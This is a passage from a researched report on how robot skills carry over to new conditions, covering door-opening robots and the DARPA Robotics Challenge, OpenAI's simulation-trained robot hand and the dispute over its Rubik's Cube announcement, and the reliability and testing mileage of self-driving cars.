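The PR2 was a wheeled robot with two arms, built by the Californian company Willow Garage. *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) describes how it drove through an office, opened the doors in its way and plugged itself into wall sockets to recharge. One method for finding doors with the PR2 used only a laser scanner, which measures the distance to many points in a room. The program looked for a flat, upright surface that could be a door, then for a small group of points on it, probably the handle, that differed from the rest of the panel in shape and in how strongly they reflected the laser. The method needed no training examples and worked on a large set of doors.

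The program has only an estimate of the arc that the hand must follow as the door opens. Suppose it places the hinge 80 cm from the handle when the true distance is 85 cm. After 60 degrees of the planned arc, the hand is 2.4 cm off the handle's true path, and after 90 degrees it is 4.8 cm off. An arm that holds rigidly to its plan will then pull against the hinge as hard as its motors can, until something slips or bends. The PR2 used *compliant control*, which makes the arm behave like a spring. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, an error of 2.4 cm produces a force of only 12 newtons, about the weight of a full one-litre bottle.

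A compliant, or springy, arm can open a door without a model of its hinge. Calvert's dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, reviews the work of Advait Jain and Charles Kemp at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who gave a wheeled robot a hook for a hand. Their program kept moving the point towards which the arm pulled, and the door guided the hook. In 2010 the robot was tested on seven cabinet doors and three drawers, and succeeded in 37 of 40 trials. An earlier robot of theirs pushed through six doors. It succeeded in 21 of 24 trials with an unlocked door, and recognised that the door was locked in all six trials with a locked one. In both studies a person had to indicate the handle, in the earlier one with a laser pointer.

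Willow Garage's first door planner could only push, and it could not handle both left-hinged and right-hinged doors. Willow Garage's *Motion Planning for Doors and Manipulation* (2009) announced a new planner, written by a summer intern, that removed both limits. Chitta, Cohen and Likhachev (2010), in *Planning for Autonomous Door Opening with a Mobile Manipulator*, explain how such a planner can be fast enough to use. Searching over every joint of the robot at once would involve too many combinations, so they searched over just four quantities: the two coordinates of the robot's base, the direction it faces, and whether the door, from its current angle, is free to swing fully shut or fully open. Because the hand has to stay on the handle, geometry then determines what the arm must do.

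The PR2 succeeded in all five push trials and all five pull trials. But the planner started with the handle already in the robot's grip and the latch released. It took its description of the door from a map of the building and assumed that nothing else moved, which ruled out a person holding the door shut.

### Eight tasks in an hour

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already run races for driverless cars when it organised the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, use a drill on a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs. Teams scored a point per task, and time broke ties. Calvert's dissertation estimates that a person could do all eight tasks in under five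 minutes.

The operators sat out of sight of the robot and depended on a radio link. A slow connection of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout, while a fast one was intermittent. At the slow rate, an uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels would take nearly thirteen minutes to arrive, but the angles of 32 joints would take only about a twentieth of a second. DARPA meant the interruptions to reward autonomy, since a robot that could carry on without a person would finish sooner. The schedule allowed full communication for parts of the course, such as driving.

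*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of their runs. DARPA's rules made the course hard in some ways, but before the contest the teams knew the characteristics of the door handle, the type of valve and the model of car, so most did not program their robots for wide variation. Most had only one plan for each task, and several practised on replicas of the course. In the terms of this report's opening section, the door task was close to a single task instance, with some variation in the robot's starting position.

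### Who opened the door

No robot in the finals was fully autonomous, and none was fully remote-controlled. The usual division of labour was that a person located the object and the program worked out the movements. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which came second, opened the door like this:

1. The robot sent back camera images and a laser scan of what was in front of it.
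2. The operator dragged a virtual door onto the scan until it lined up with the real one. This gave the program the positions of the handle and the hinge.
3. The program placed a prepared list of hand movements relative to the virtual door.
4. The operator stepped through the list one movement at a time.

Once the operator had lined up the virtual door, the script did not use the cameras or the laser again, so the operator had to notice if the hand slipped off the handle.

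A joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, WPI-CMU, went a little further, with a program that could detect the door and plan the arm movements by itself while a person approved the critical steps. In the finals, the operator still helped locate the door because that was more reliable. The team reported 7 minutes 40 seconds for a push door, which would have used about an eighth of the hour, and 9 minutes 23 seconds for a pull door.

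Operating these robots took skill and often several people. *A General-Purpose System For Teleoperation Of The DRC-HUBO Humanoid Robot* (2015) describes how three operators shared control of a robot with 32 joints at the preliminary trials of 2013, where its tasks included a door. *Technical Overview of Team DRC-Hubo@UNLV's Approach to the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2017) describes how the team prepared for the finals by building on methods that other roboticists had already verified and used widely, because it valued reliability within the one-hour limit more than novelty.

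### Results, and falls at the door

Three teams completed all eight tasks in one of their two runs. Team KAIST from South Korea won with a time of 44 minutes, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). *Winners of DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals Announced* (Ball, 2015) lists the prizes as two million dollars for KAIST, one million for IHMC and half a million for Tartan Rescue, a second Carnegie Mellon team.

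The door was a problem even for good robots. Dzieza reported in *Behind the scenes at the final DARPA Robotics Challenge* that Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, a robot of about 200 kg that moved on tracks, opened the door and promptly fell through it. Knight (2015) wrote in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that some of the world's most advanced rescue robots had failed at something no more complex than a doorknob. In the rehearsal, the WPI-CMU robot was stepping sideways through the doorway when the padded cage around its head caught on the frame. Its software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground by delaying the next step. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes this strategy of stopping early and letting a remote operator sort out the problem. The team completed both of its runs without a fall, but the strategy was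 slow, and one run ended only about 30 seconds inside the limit.

Operators caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no case in which a robot fell because it was moving too fast, although hurrying did make operators press the wrong buttons. They were also startled that no robot held the door frame to steady itself, as an unsteady person would. Touching the frame makes the task mechanically easier but much harder to program, because every new contact changes the equations that the balance controller has to solve.

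They concluded that, of the teams that tried every task, only CHIMP and their own would have been any use in a disaster where nobody could go in to rescue the robot. The judgement favours their own approach, but the number of robots that needed people to pick them up supports it. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up. They wrote that "there is something wrong with robotics". The field was full of convincing videos, but most robots did badly once somebody else controlled the test.

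### Why a working program stops working

A hand-written program generalises well over the quantities it measures. If it locates the door handle and defines every hand movement relative to the handle, a handle five centimetres higher makes no difference, provided the arm can reach. The program does not generalise at all over a quantity that an engineer fixed in advance. IHMC's programs from the years after the challenge contained many such constants, and changing one meant editing the code.

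A hand-written program can run exactly as written and still fail on a door that differs from the one it was written for. To program the turn of a lever handle, the engineer tries larger and larger turns until the latch releases, then adds a margin. On a lever with a stiffer spring, the same command leaves the hand short of its target and the latch still in the frame, but the program goes on to pull the door. Similarly, the programmed footsteps through the doorway assume that the door panel stays where the arm left it, so a strong door closer can push the panel into the robot's side.

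The teams' reports describe several failures of this sort, most of them away from the door. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell as it came off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable on its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on its battery for the first time. These were all small distribution shifts, like the one that broke the shirt-folding policy described earlier. In a hand-written program, though, an engineer can usually find the wrong number and correct it.

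Small failure rates also compound when a task has several stages. In 2015 Brian Axelrod and Wesley Huang programmed a tracked robot to open several kinds of door, with a separate routine for each. The operator told the program whether the door was push or pull and what handle it had. The robot got through a push door with a knob in 63 seconds and a pull door with a knob in 128, but it succeeded only about 60% of the time, because a failure at any stage ended the run. Four stages that each work 88% of the time would produce that figure (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

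### The method since 2015

Engineers have since built retries into their programs. In the branching program that Calvert and colleagues wrote at IHMC, the top-level routine restarts an action such as "turn the handle" if the door falls shut. The operator can edit the program while the robot is running, without restarting it. The team also replaced the operator's virtual door with a neural network that finds the handle, trained on about 1,000 real and 1,000 computer-generated images, but the movements are still hand-written.

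IHMC's humanoid Nadia got through six variations of door. It took under 20 seconds for push doors and about ten seconds more for pull doors, whereas IHMC's program for an older humanoid needed 106 seconds for a pull door in 2021. Every door had to be closed at the start, because the program could not detect the frame. The doors were laboratory mock-ups with real handles but no top to the frame, since a cable and hose connected the robot to its hydraulic pump and it could not safely fall. Nadia's shoulders took up 85% of the doorway's width, so the engineers had to design narrower steps to stop it swaying into the sides.

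Such programs can be very reliable on a door that the engineers have tuned them for. Calvert's dissertation reports 32 successful openings in a row by one humanoid, and runs of 11 and 12 by another. When a person pulled a door shut four times during one attempt, the robot tried again each time and got through. But each streak came from a single laboratory door, and even for that door, 32 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9%. The streaks also left out walking through the doorway, because the walking controller was too unreliable to risk the robot. Tests published in 2025 give better evidence of everyday use. A wheeled robot with an arm carried items around an elderly-care facility and a university building, and it succeeded in opening doors more than 88% of the time at both sites.

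Calvert also timed how long it took an engineer to produce a working program, which hardly anyone else has published:

| Robot | Door | Engineer's working time | What the program could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, 2023 | laboratory, push | 33 minutes | open the door, with a printed marker to locate it; a person steered the last steps |
| Unitree H1-2, 2026 | laboratory, pull | 32 minutes | open the door from a standing start |
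| Alex, January 2026 | laboratory, pull | 11 hours 10 minutes | approach, open and walk through |
| Alex, February 2026 | laboratory, push | 2 hours | approach, open and walk through |
| Alex, March 2026 | break room, pull | 1 hour 54 minutes | approach, open and walk through |

The break-room door in the last row had its hinge on the opposite side from the laboratory pull door, so the engineer started from a mirror image of a working program. The new door was also harder to open and had no closer. Retuning the lever turn, the pull and the footsteps for these differences took nearly two hours. A new door still needed retuning by hand, but this took an afternoon instead of days of programming.

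Whether two hours per door is good enough depends on where the robot works. At that rate, one engineer could cover a thousand doors in about a year of full-time work, which may be reasonable for a company with many similar buildings. A household robot would need an expert to visit whenever it came to an unfamiliar door. Calvert estimates that his method adapts to a new type of door 50 to 100 times faster than retraining a learned system such as Xue and colleagues', though he inferred the retraining times instead of measuring them. He hopes to extend his method to common household chores, but concedes that the real world may be too diverse for anything except large learned systems.

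## OpenAI's robot hand and the step from simulation to reality, 2018–2021

The hand-written door programs of 2010–2015 could handle only the variation their engineers had planned for. Reinforcement learning in a simulator could instead train a policy on so many versions of a task that it learned to handle the differences. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's. In 2018 its policy, trained entirely in simulation, turned a block in a real robot hand. In 2019 another policy trained in simulation did so with a Rubik's Cube, and OpenAI presented this as groundwork for general-purpose robots.

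### Why roboticists train in simulation

A simulator computes, in small steps of time, how a virtual robot and the objects around it move when forces act on them. Its main attraction is speed. OpenAI's computers simulated about a hundred years of practice with the block in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times faster than one real hand could have practised. A virtual hand never breaks or hurts anybody, and the program puts a dropped block back at once, while in a laboratory somebody has to pick it up. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also points out that experiments can be repeated exactly in a simulator, which is impossible on a physical robot.

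The drawback is that every simulator is an approximation. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the *performance gap* of a policy π, which is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the policy's average score. The performance gap is what this account calls the sim-to-real gap. It can be small even when the simulator is crude, provided the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. But a policy can also score well because of those errors, for instance by gripping a handle in a way that only the simulated physics allows.

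The errors have several sources:

- When a finger presses on a handle, both surfaces deform slightly, and the contact can stick, slip or break. Most simulators use rigid bodies and simplified friction rules, because anything more accurate is too slow.
- Friction, mass and damping are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear.
- Real motors have play in their gears and respond late, and a draining battery weakens them.
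- A simulator knows exactly where everything is, while a real robot has to work it out from camera images that vary with the lighting and the camera's calibration.

Delays can be hard to spot. OpenAI's team noticed that one engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues with the same policy. His faster laptop hid a timing bug.

### A wrong door and a missing door

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists four gaps. The first three are errors in perception, motors and contact. The fourth is that the robot meets situations that did not come up in training, and this gap would remain even if the simulator were perfect.

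Suppose a robot trained in simulation fails on a real fire door. The simulated door may have the right weight and closer but a latch that slides freely, while the real one sticks. Or the simulator may be accurate, but the closers on its training doors pulled with 10 to 30 newtons, and this one pulls with 45. More accurate physics would fix only the latch problem. Training with stronger closers would fix the other problem, but would help with the latch only by luck.

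Engineers can tell these failures apart by measuring the real door, building a copy of it in the simulator and running the policy on the copy. If the policy fails there too, its training did not cover such a door. If it succeeds on the copy but fails on the real door, the simulation is inaccurate. The test depends on accurate measurements, and the quantities that matter most, such as friction, are among the hardest to measure. A policy can also fail for both reasons at once.

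### Randomising the simulator

OpenAI's first system, Dactyl, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with 24 joints, about as many as a human hand. Its control policy had to turn a block in the palm to a requested orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes the simulator as a coarse approximation that could not represent the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretch in the tendons that move the fingers.

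The team used domain randomisation, changing friction, mass, lighting and many other properties between simulated attempts, rather than trying to make the simulator accurate. These values could not be inferred from a single observation, so the team gave the policy a memory, which let it infer them from how the block responded. In simulation, a policy with memory achieved about twice as many rotations as one without.

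On the real hand, policies trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 successes in a row when motion-tracking sensors located the block, and 11.5 when cameras did. Policies trained without it had a median of zero. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomisation and about 3 years without it.

The same experiments suggest that randomisation can make up for a wrong value of something the simulator represents, but helps much less with an effect the simulator leaves out. The team printed an octagonal prism and trained a new policy for it, keeping the variations designed for the block, and the hand handled it well. A policy for a sphere managed only a few successes in a row. OpenAI suggested that this was because nothing in the simulator had varied how objects roll.

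### Automatic domain randomisation

People had to choose the ranges by hand. If a range is too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if it is too wide, the policy may never learn the task. Ranges that worked could also stop working when the hardware changed. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 block policy on their modified equipment, and its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0.

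Their answer was *automatic domain randomisation*, or ADR, which adjusts the ranges during training:

1. Start every range at a single value, measured on the real robot where possible.
2. Pick one property at random, such as gravity, and one end of its range. Set gravity to exactly that value, and draw every other property at random from its own current range.
3. Run the policy there and record how many successes it achieves.
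4. When there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

Between these tests, the policy trains on values drawn from the current ranges. Suppose the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes, the step is 0.1, and the upper end for gravity is 10.6 metres per second squared. An average of 23 successes at 10.6 moves the end to 10.7, an average of 15 leaves it at 10.6, and an average of 8 moves it back to 10.5. The task therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. In simulation, policies trained with ADR learned faster than policies trained from scratch with wide, fixed ranges.

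Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the randomisation by its entropy per property,

H = (1/d) × Σ ln(highᵢ − lowᵢ),

where d is the number of properties, low and high are the ends of each range, and ln is the natural logarithm. By the end of training on the Rubik's Cube, the cube's size ranged from 0.049 to 0.066 metres, its mass from 0.036 to 0.158 kilograms, gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the simulator's time step from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds. The widths are 0.017, 0.122, 8 and 0.08, so for these four properties alone

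H = (−4.07 − 2.10 + 2.08 − 2.53)/4 ≈ −1.66.

The minus sign has no special meaning, because the value of H depends on the units. Only differences between values of H for the same properties matter. Doubling the range for gravity would add ln 2 to the sum and so raise H by 0.17. If H rises by x, the geometric mean of the ranges' widths has grown by a factor of eˣ.

ADR pushes one property at a time to the limit of its range while the others take random values, so it seldom tests a cube that is at once unusually large, heavy and slippery. A policy may cope with each extreme but fail on a combination, as with the door closer that matters more on a pull door. People also still decide which properties can vary.

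On the block, however, the gain was clear. The table shows the average number of successes, out of a possible 50.

| Policy for turning the block | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, about 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with equal training time did almost equally well in simulation, but one did five times better on the robot. A high score in simulation is a poor guide to success in reality. The contrast was even greater for the network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. Without randomisation, its orientation error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

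### The Rubik's Cube trials

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces turn, and they jam if misaligned. The policy learned two actions, turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. An ordinary program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out one at a time. Only handling the cube and estimating its position from images were learned.

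The hand stood in a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips. The team mostly used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. They also tried an ordinary cube with one corner cut from each centre sticker, so that the cameras alone could track the faces. Over several months, the policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, using 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

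Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the real hand. They chose one random scramble and had the hand apply it to a solved cube, which is as hard as undoing it and easier to set up correctly. The scramble required 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips). They also recorded how often the hand completed at least half the steps.

| Policy | How the system tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
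|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months, second-best policy | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, best policy | cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The headline figures come from the fourth row. The success rate is 60% for a cube that needs 15 face turns and 20% for one that needs 26, the most any cube can need. Most well-scrambled cubes need between 15 and 26.

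With ten trials, these rates are very uncertain. Two successes are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and six with 26% to 88%. The difference between the best and second-best policies is too small to rely on given their statistical errors, and their ranges were almost equally wide. The contrast with the hand-set ranges is much firmer. H was at least 1.05 higher for the best policy, which means its ranges were about 2.9 times as wide, although that policy also trained for far longer.

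If the steps are independent, a 20% chance of completing all 43 corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step. The hand would need about 99.8% per step to finish the full scramble nine times out of ten.

The team also disturbed the hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these disturbances, but it still managed several turns and flips under each one. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how much the disturbances reduced its success, so the tests do not establish how reliably it could cope with them.

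Better evidence of adaptation comes from 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory or changed the physics partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. A separate small network could predict from the policy's memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The policy was apparently inferring the physics while it handled the cube. This approach suits a cube because the task allows many small movements. A person-sized robot pulling a heavy door may have only a second or two to adapt to the strength of the closer.

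ADR transferred a policy from thousands of simulated cubes and hands to one physical hand, and all ten trials used the same scramble. Under the earlier variance formula, we cannot estimate how much results vary between hands from ten trials on one hand. The result is strong evidence that simulation can prepare a policy for a real machine it has never trained on, but only weak evidence of how the policy would perform with other hands or objects.

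### The dispute over the announcement

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, the 2019 post announcing the work, OpenAI said the team had chosen the cube because they believed that training a hand for such complex tasks would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. Peter Welinder, one of the team's leaders, told the BBC that they chose a hand partly because people use their hands for cooking as well as for puzzles.

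Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI publicity, objected within days. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he thought the work impressive but misdescribed, and suggested a title about manipulating the cube instead of solving it. He complained that the solving method was not learned, that the cube contained sensors, that the hand succeeded on the hardest cubes only 20% of the time, and that the skill did not extend to other objects. In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he asked whether such a system would work for opening bottles, and how much retraining it would need.

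OpenAI's defenders could fairly point out that the post named Kociemba's algorithm and explained that the networks handled only perception and movement. It also gave the 60% and 20% figures near the top. Liang and Kurenkov agreed in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the post and the paper had made the division of labour clear. Many readers still missed it. The Washington Post ran a headline about a hand that had learned to solve the cube on its own, and later corrected the article. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he was saddened by "all the bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*.

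Marcus had the stronger case on the sensors. The post listed the cube with sensors among its prototypes but didn't say that its success rates came from that cube. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, acknowledged that results without the sensors were weaker. When Marcus said that success on a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." But the paper reports no successes in ten trials of exactly this case. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the hand might have succeeded on another occasion.

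In the BBC's *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, called ADR genuine progress but the demonstration showmanship. He thought a robot able to shuffle cards like a croupier could be 10 to 20 years away. The question about bottles mattered most for generalisation. A bottle would have needed at least a new simulated object and a new round of training, as the prism did. OpenAI had shown that more simulated variety and more computing power could transfer one skill from a simulator to a robot. Treating this as progress towards general-purpose hands, without testing other tasks, is the first-step fallacy.

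### OpenAI leaves robotics and returns

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, and the news came out in July 2021 through an interview with Zaremba. In Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, he explained that the team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself. He had since concluded that robotics had no equivalent of the huge amounts of text that language models learned from before practising any particular task. He still believed in the approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI was trying to build general intelligence and could make faster progress towards that elsewhere. The closure is therefore evidence that the method was a slow route to OpenAI's goal, not that it had failed.

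Other groups continued to use the method. *DeXtreme* (2022), inspired mainly by OpenAI's work, trained a policy in simulation to turn objects in the hand and transferred it to a real robot. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) did the same with a 7-centimetre cube, a low-cost hand and a single camera, again randomising the robot's properties and the cube's mass and friction. The cube sometimes got stuck between the fingers and the palm.

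A robot hand now solves small cubes much more reliably, but without practising in simulation. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded a person operating a robot hand remotely and trained a policy on 435 successful turns, about half an hour of data. The policy completed 297 of 300 turns. With a separate solver and a routine for putting the cube on the table to change grip, the system solved all ten scrambled cubes in an average of 137 seconds.

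The comparison with OpenAI's hand is inexact because Liang and colleagues used a 2×2×2 cube, which has fewer pieces and needs fewer moves, put coded markers on it, and gave their policy touch readings from the fingertips. The policy learned only two kinds of turn. Their result shows that a little real data can replace a great deal of simulated practice when the task is narrow, but, like OpenAI's, it is not evidence about bottles.

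OpenAI built a new robotics team in 2024 and worked with the humanoid-robot company Figure until early 2025. By September 2026 it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May (Huxiu, *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略*, 2026). Some of the jobs involved running large sites where real robots would collect the data that Zaremba had said was missing. In October Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was building a humanoid robot and that its "brain" was harder to make than its body (Parvez, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, 2026).

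In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team again, this time to move robotics closer to its main models. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers joined the main research group, while the hardware and applied staff joined the division that builds products. OpenAI said that its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models instead. Altman aims to demonstrate the humanoid publicly for the first time in 2027.

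In 2019 OpenAI was scaling up practice on one task. It is now betting that a model trained on language, code and images will carry over to many tasks. Physical contact may still be the main difficulty. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well on coarse movements but succeeded only 10% of the time on a jigsaw task that required precise contact and force control.

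## Self-driving cars, from one route to every road

Driving avoids the fine contact that makes hand manipulation and opening doors difficult. A car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes) and should touch only the road. Driving is also the robot skill with the best-documented promises, because company heads named the years when self-driving cars would arrive.

One trip along one route is a task instance, but the task class depends on what a company claims its car can do. Engineers call it *high automation* when a car drives itself without human help only under certain conditions, such as within one city in good weather, and *full automation* when it can do so wherever and whenever a person could drive. Many people who forecast "self-driving cars" did not say which they meant.

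### Races and chosen routes

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed Ernst Dickmanns's car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes.

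DARPA, which later organised the humanoid contest, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. Fifteen vehicles started the 142-mile (229 km) course, and the best covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the eleven starters finished.

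The desert courses had no oncoming traffic, and the 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Progress from 5% of a course to all of it in nineteen months therefore made self-driving look closer to solved than it was.

Google hired several people from the winning teams and began its own project in 2009. Its first goal was to complete ten chosen routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over, which it did in 2010. The team could repeat a route until a run succeeded, so meeting the goal required much less reliability than it seemed to. A car that needs a person every 43 miles on average will still complete 100 miles unaided about one time in ten. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. Not every takeover prevents a crash, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between them shows how far a car that completed a route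 could still be from a finished product.

### What companies promised

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty dated forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Brooks judges that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 came true. He chose the list, so it does not show how common such forecasts were, but Mitchell found that a different set of forecasts, all for 2020, also failed to come true. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts, including several from Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

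| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | some Phoenix residents had rides from 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
| Nissan, 2015 | ready with autonomous driving by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance, but no car that drove itself |
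| Ford, 2016 | taxis without steering wheels or pedals in service by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| General Motors, 2017 | driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022, stopped in 2023 and closed in 2024 |
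| Waymo, 2018 | up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | about 1,500 Jaguars in service in May 2025 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | over a million cars with full self-driving within a year | in summer 2026 Tesla's few taxis still had a person on board or in a car behind |

Ford's forecast came to nothing, while Google's came true in a reduced form and several years late. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, looks at estimates of Waymo's fleets, whose exact size the company keeps secret. Four million trips a month would be about 130,000 a day, roughly an eighth of what Waymo had hoped for by the early 2020s.

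### The long tail

Most driving consists of a small number of common situations. The rest is the *long tail*, situations that are individually rare but together common. Suppose there are a million kinds of unusual situation and each comes up once in 100 million miles. A driver will probably never meet any particular one, but will meet one of the million every 100 miles on average.

Suppose also that a car can cope with a kind of situation only after its makers have seen an example. After 10 million miles of testing, they have seen about 10% of the kinds, and the car still meets an unfamiliar one every 110 miles. After 100 million miles they have seen 63%, but the car still meets an unfamiliar one about every 270 miles. In this simple example, a billion miles would cover almost everything. Real situations differ in frequency, and some come up once in many billions of miles, so the makers never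 see them all. Testing also finds the common ones first, so Bar-Hillel's warning about counting solved problems applies here.

A self-driving car does not need to have seen every kind of obstacle. If it has learned to brake for any large object in its lane, it can deal with a sofa or an escaped horse. It can also stop and ask for help, though this is much safer on a quiet street than on a freeway. But sometimes the usual safe response is the wrong one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

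Brooks describes a milder case from November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading on his steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, and it tried twice more before turning round. He thinks a remote worker had redirected it, and that any human driver would have understood the situation at once.

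Rare situations also come in clusters. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests piled up faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A fleet of 1,000 cars needs eight or nine remote workers if each car asks for help every two hours and each request takes a minute to answer. If a power cut makes every car ask every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 workers.

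### How many miles would be enough

Rare failures are as hard to measure as they are to prevent. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study for RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation that gave 299 doors earlier, with miles in place of doors, gives the distance without a death needed for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people:

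n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸),

or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by then.

A single death would make this test fail, even if the cars were as safe as people. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars are 20% safer than people. Measuring the rate that precisely means observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur. Showing the 20% improvement takes even more miles. The table gives the miles required, all at 95% confidence.

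| What the testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no worse than people, if the cars never fail | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the cars' rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

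The bottom row depends heavily on how much better the cars are. The formula behind it is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²,

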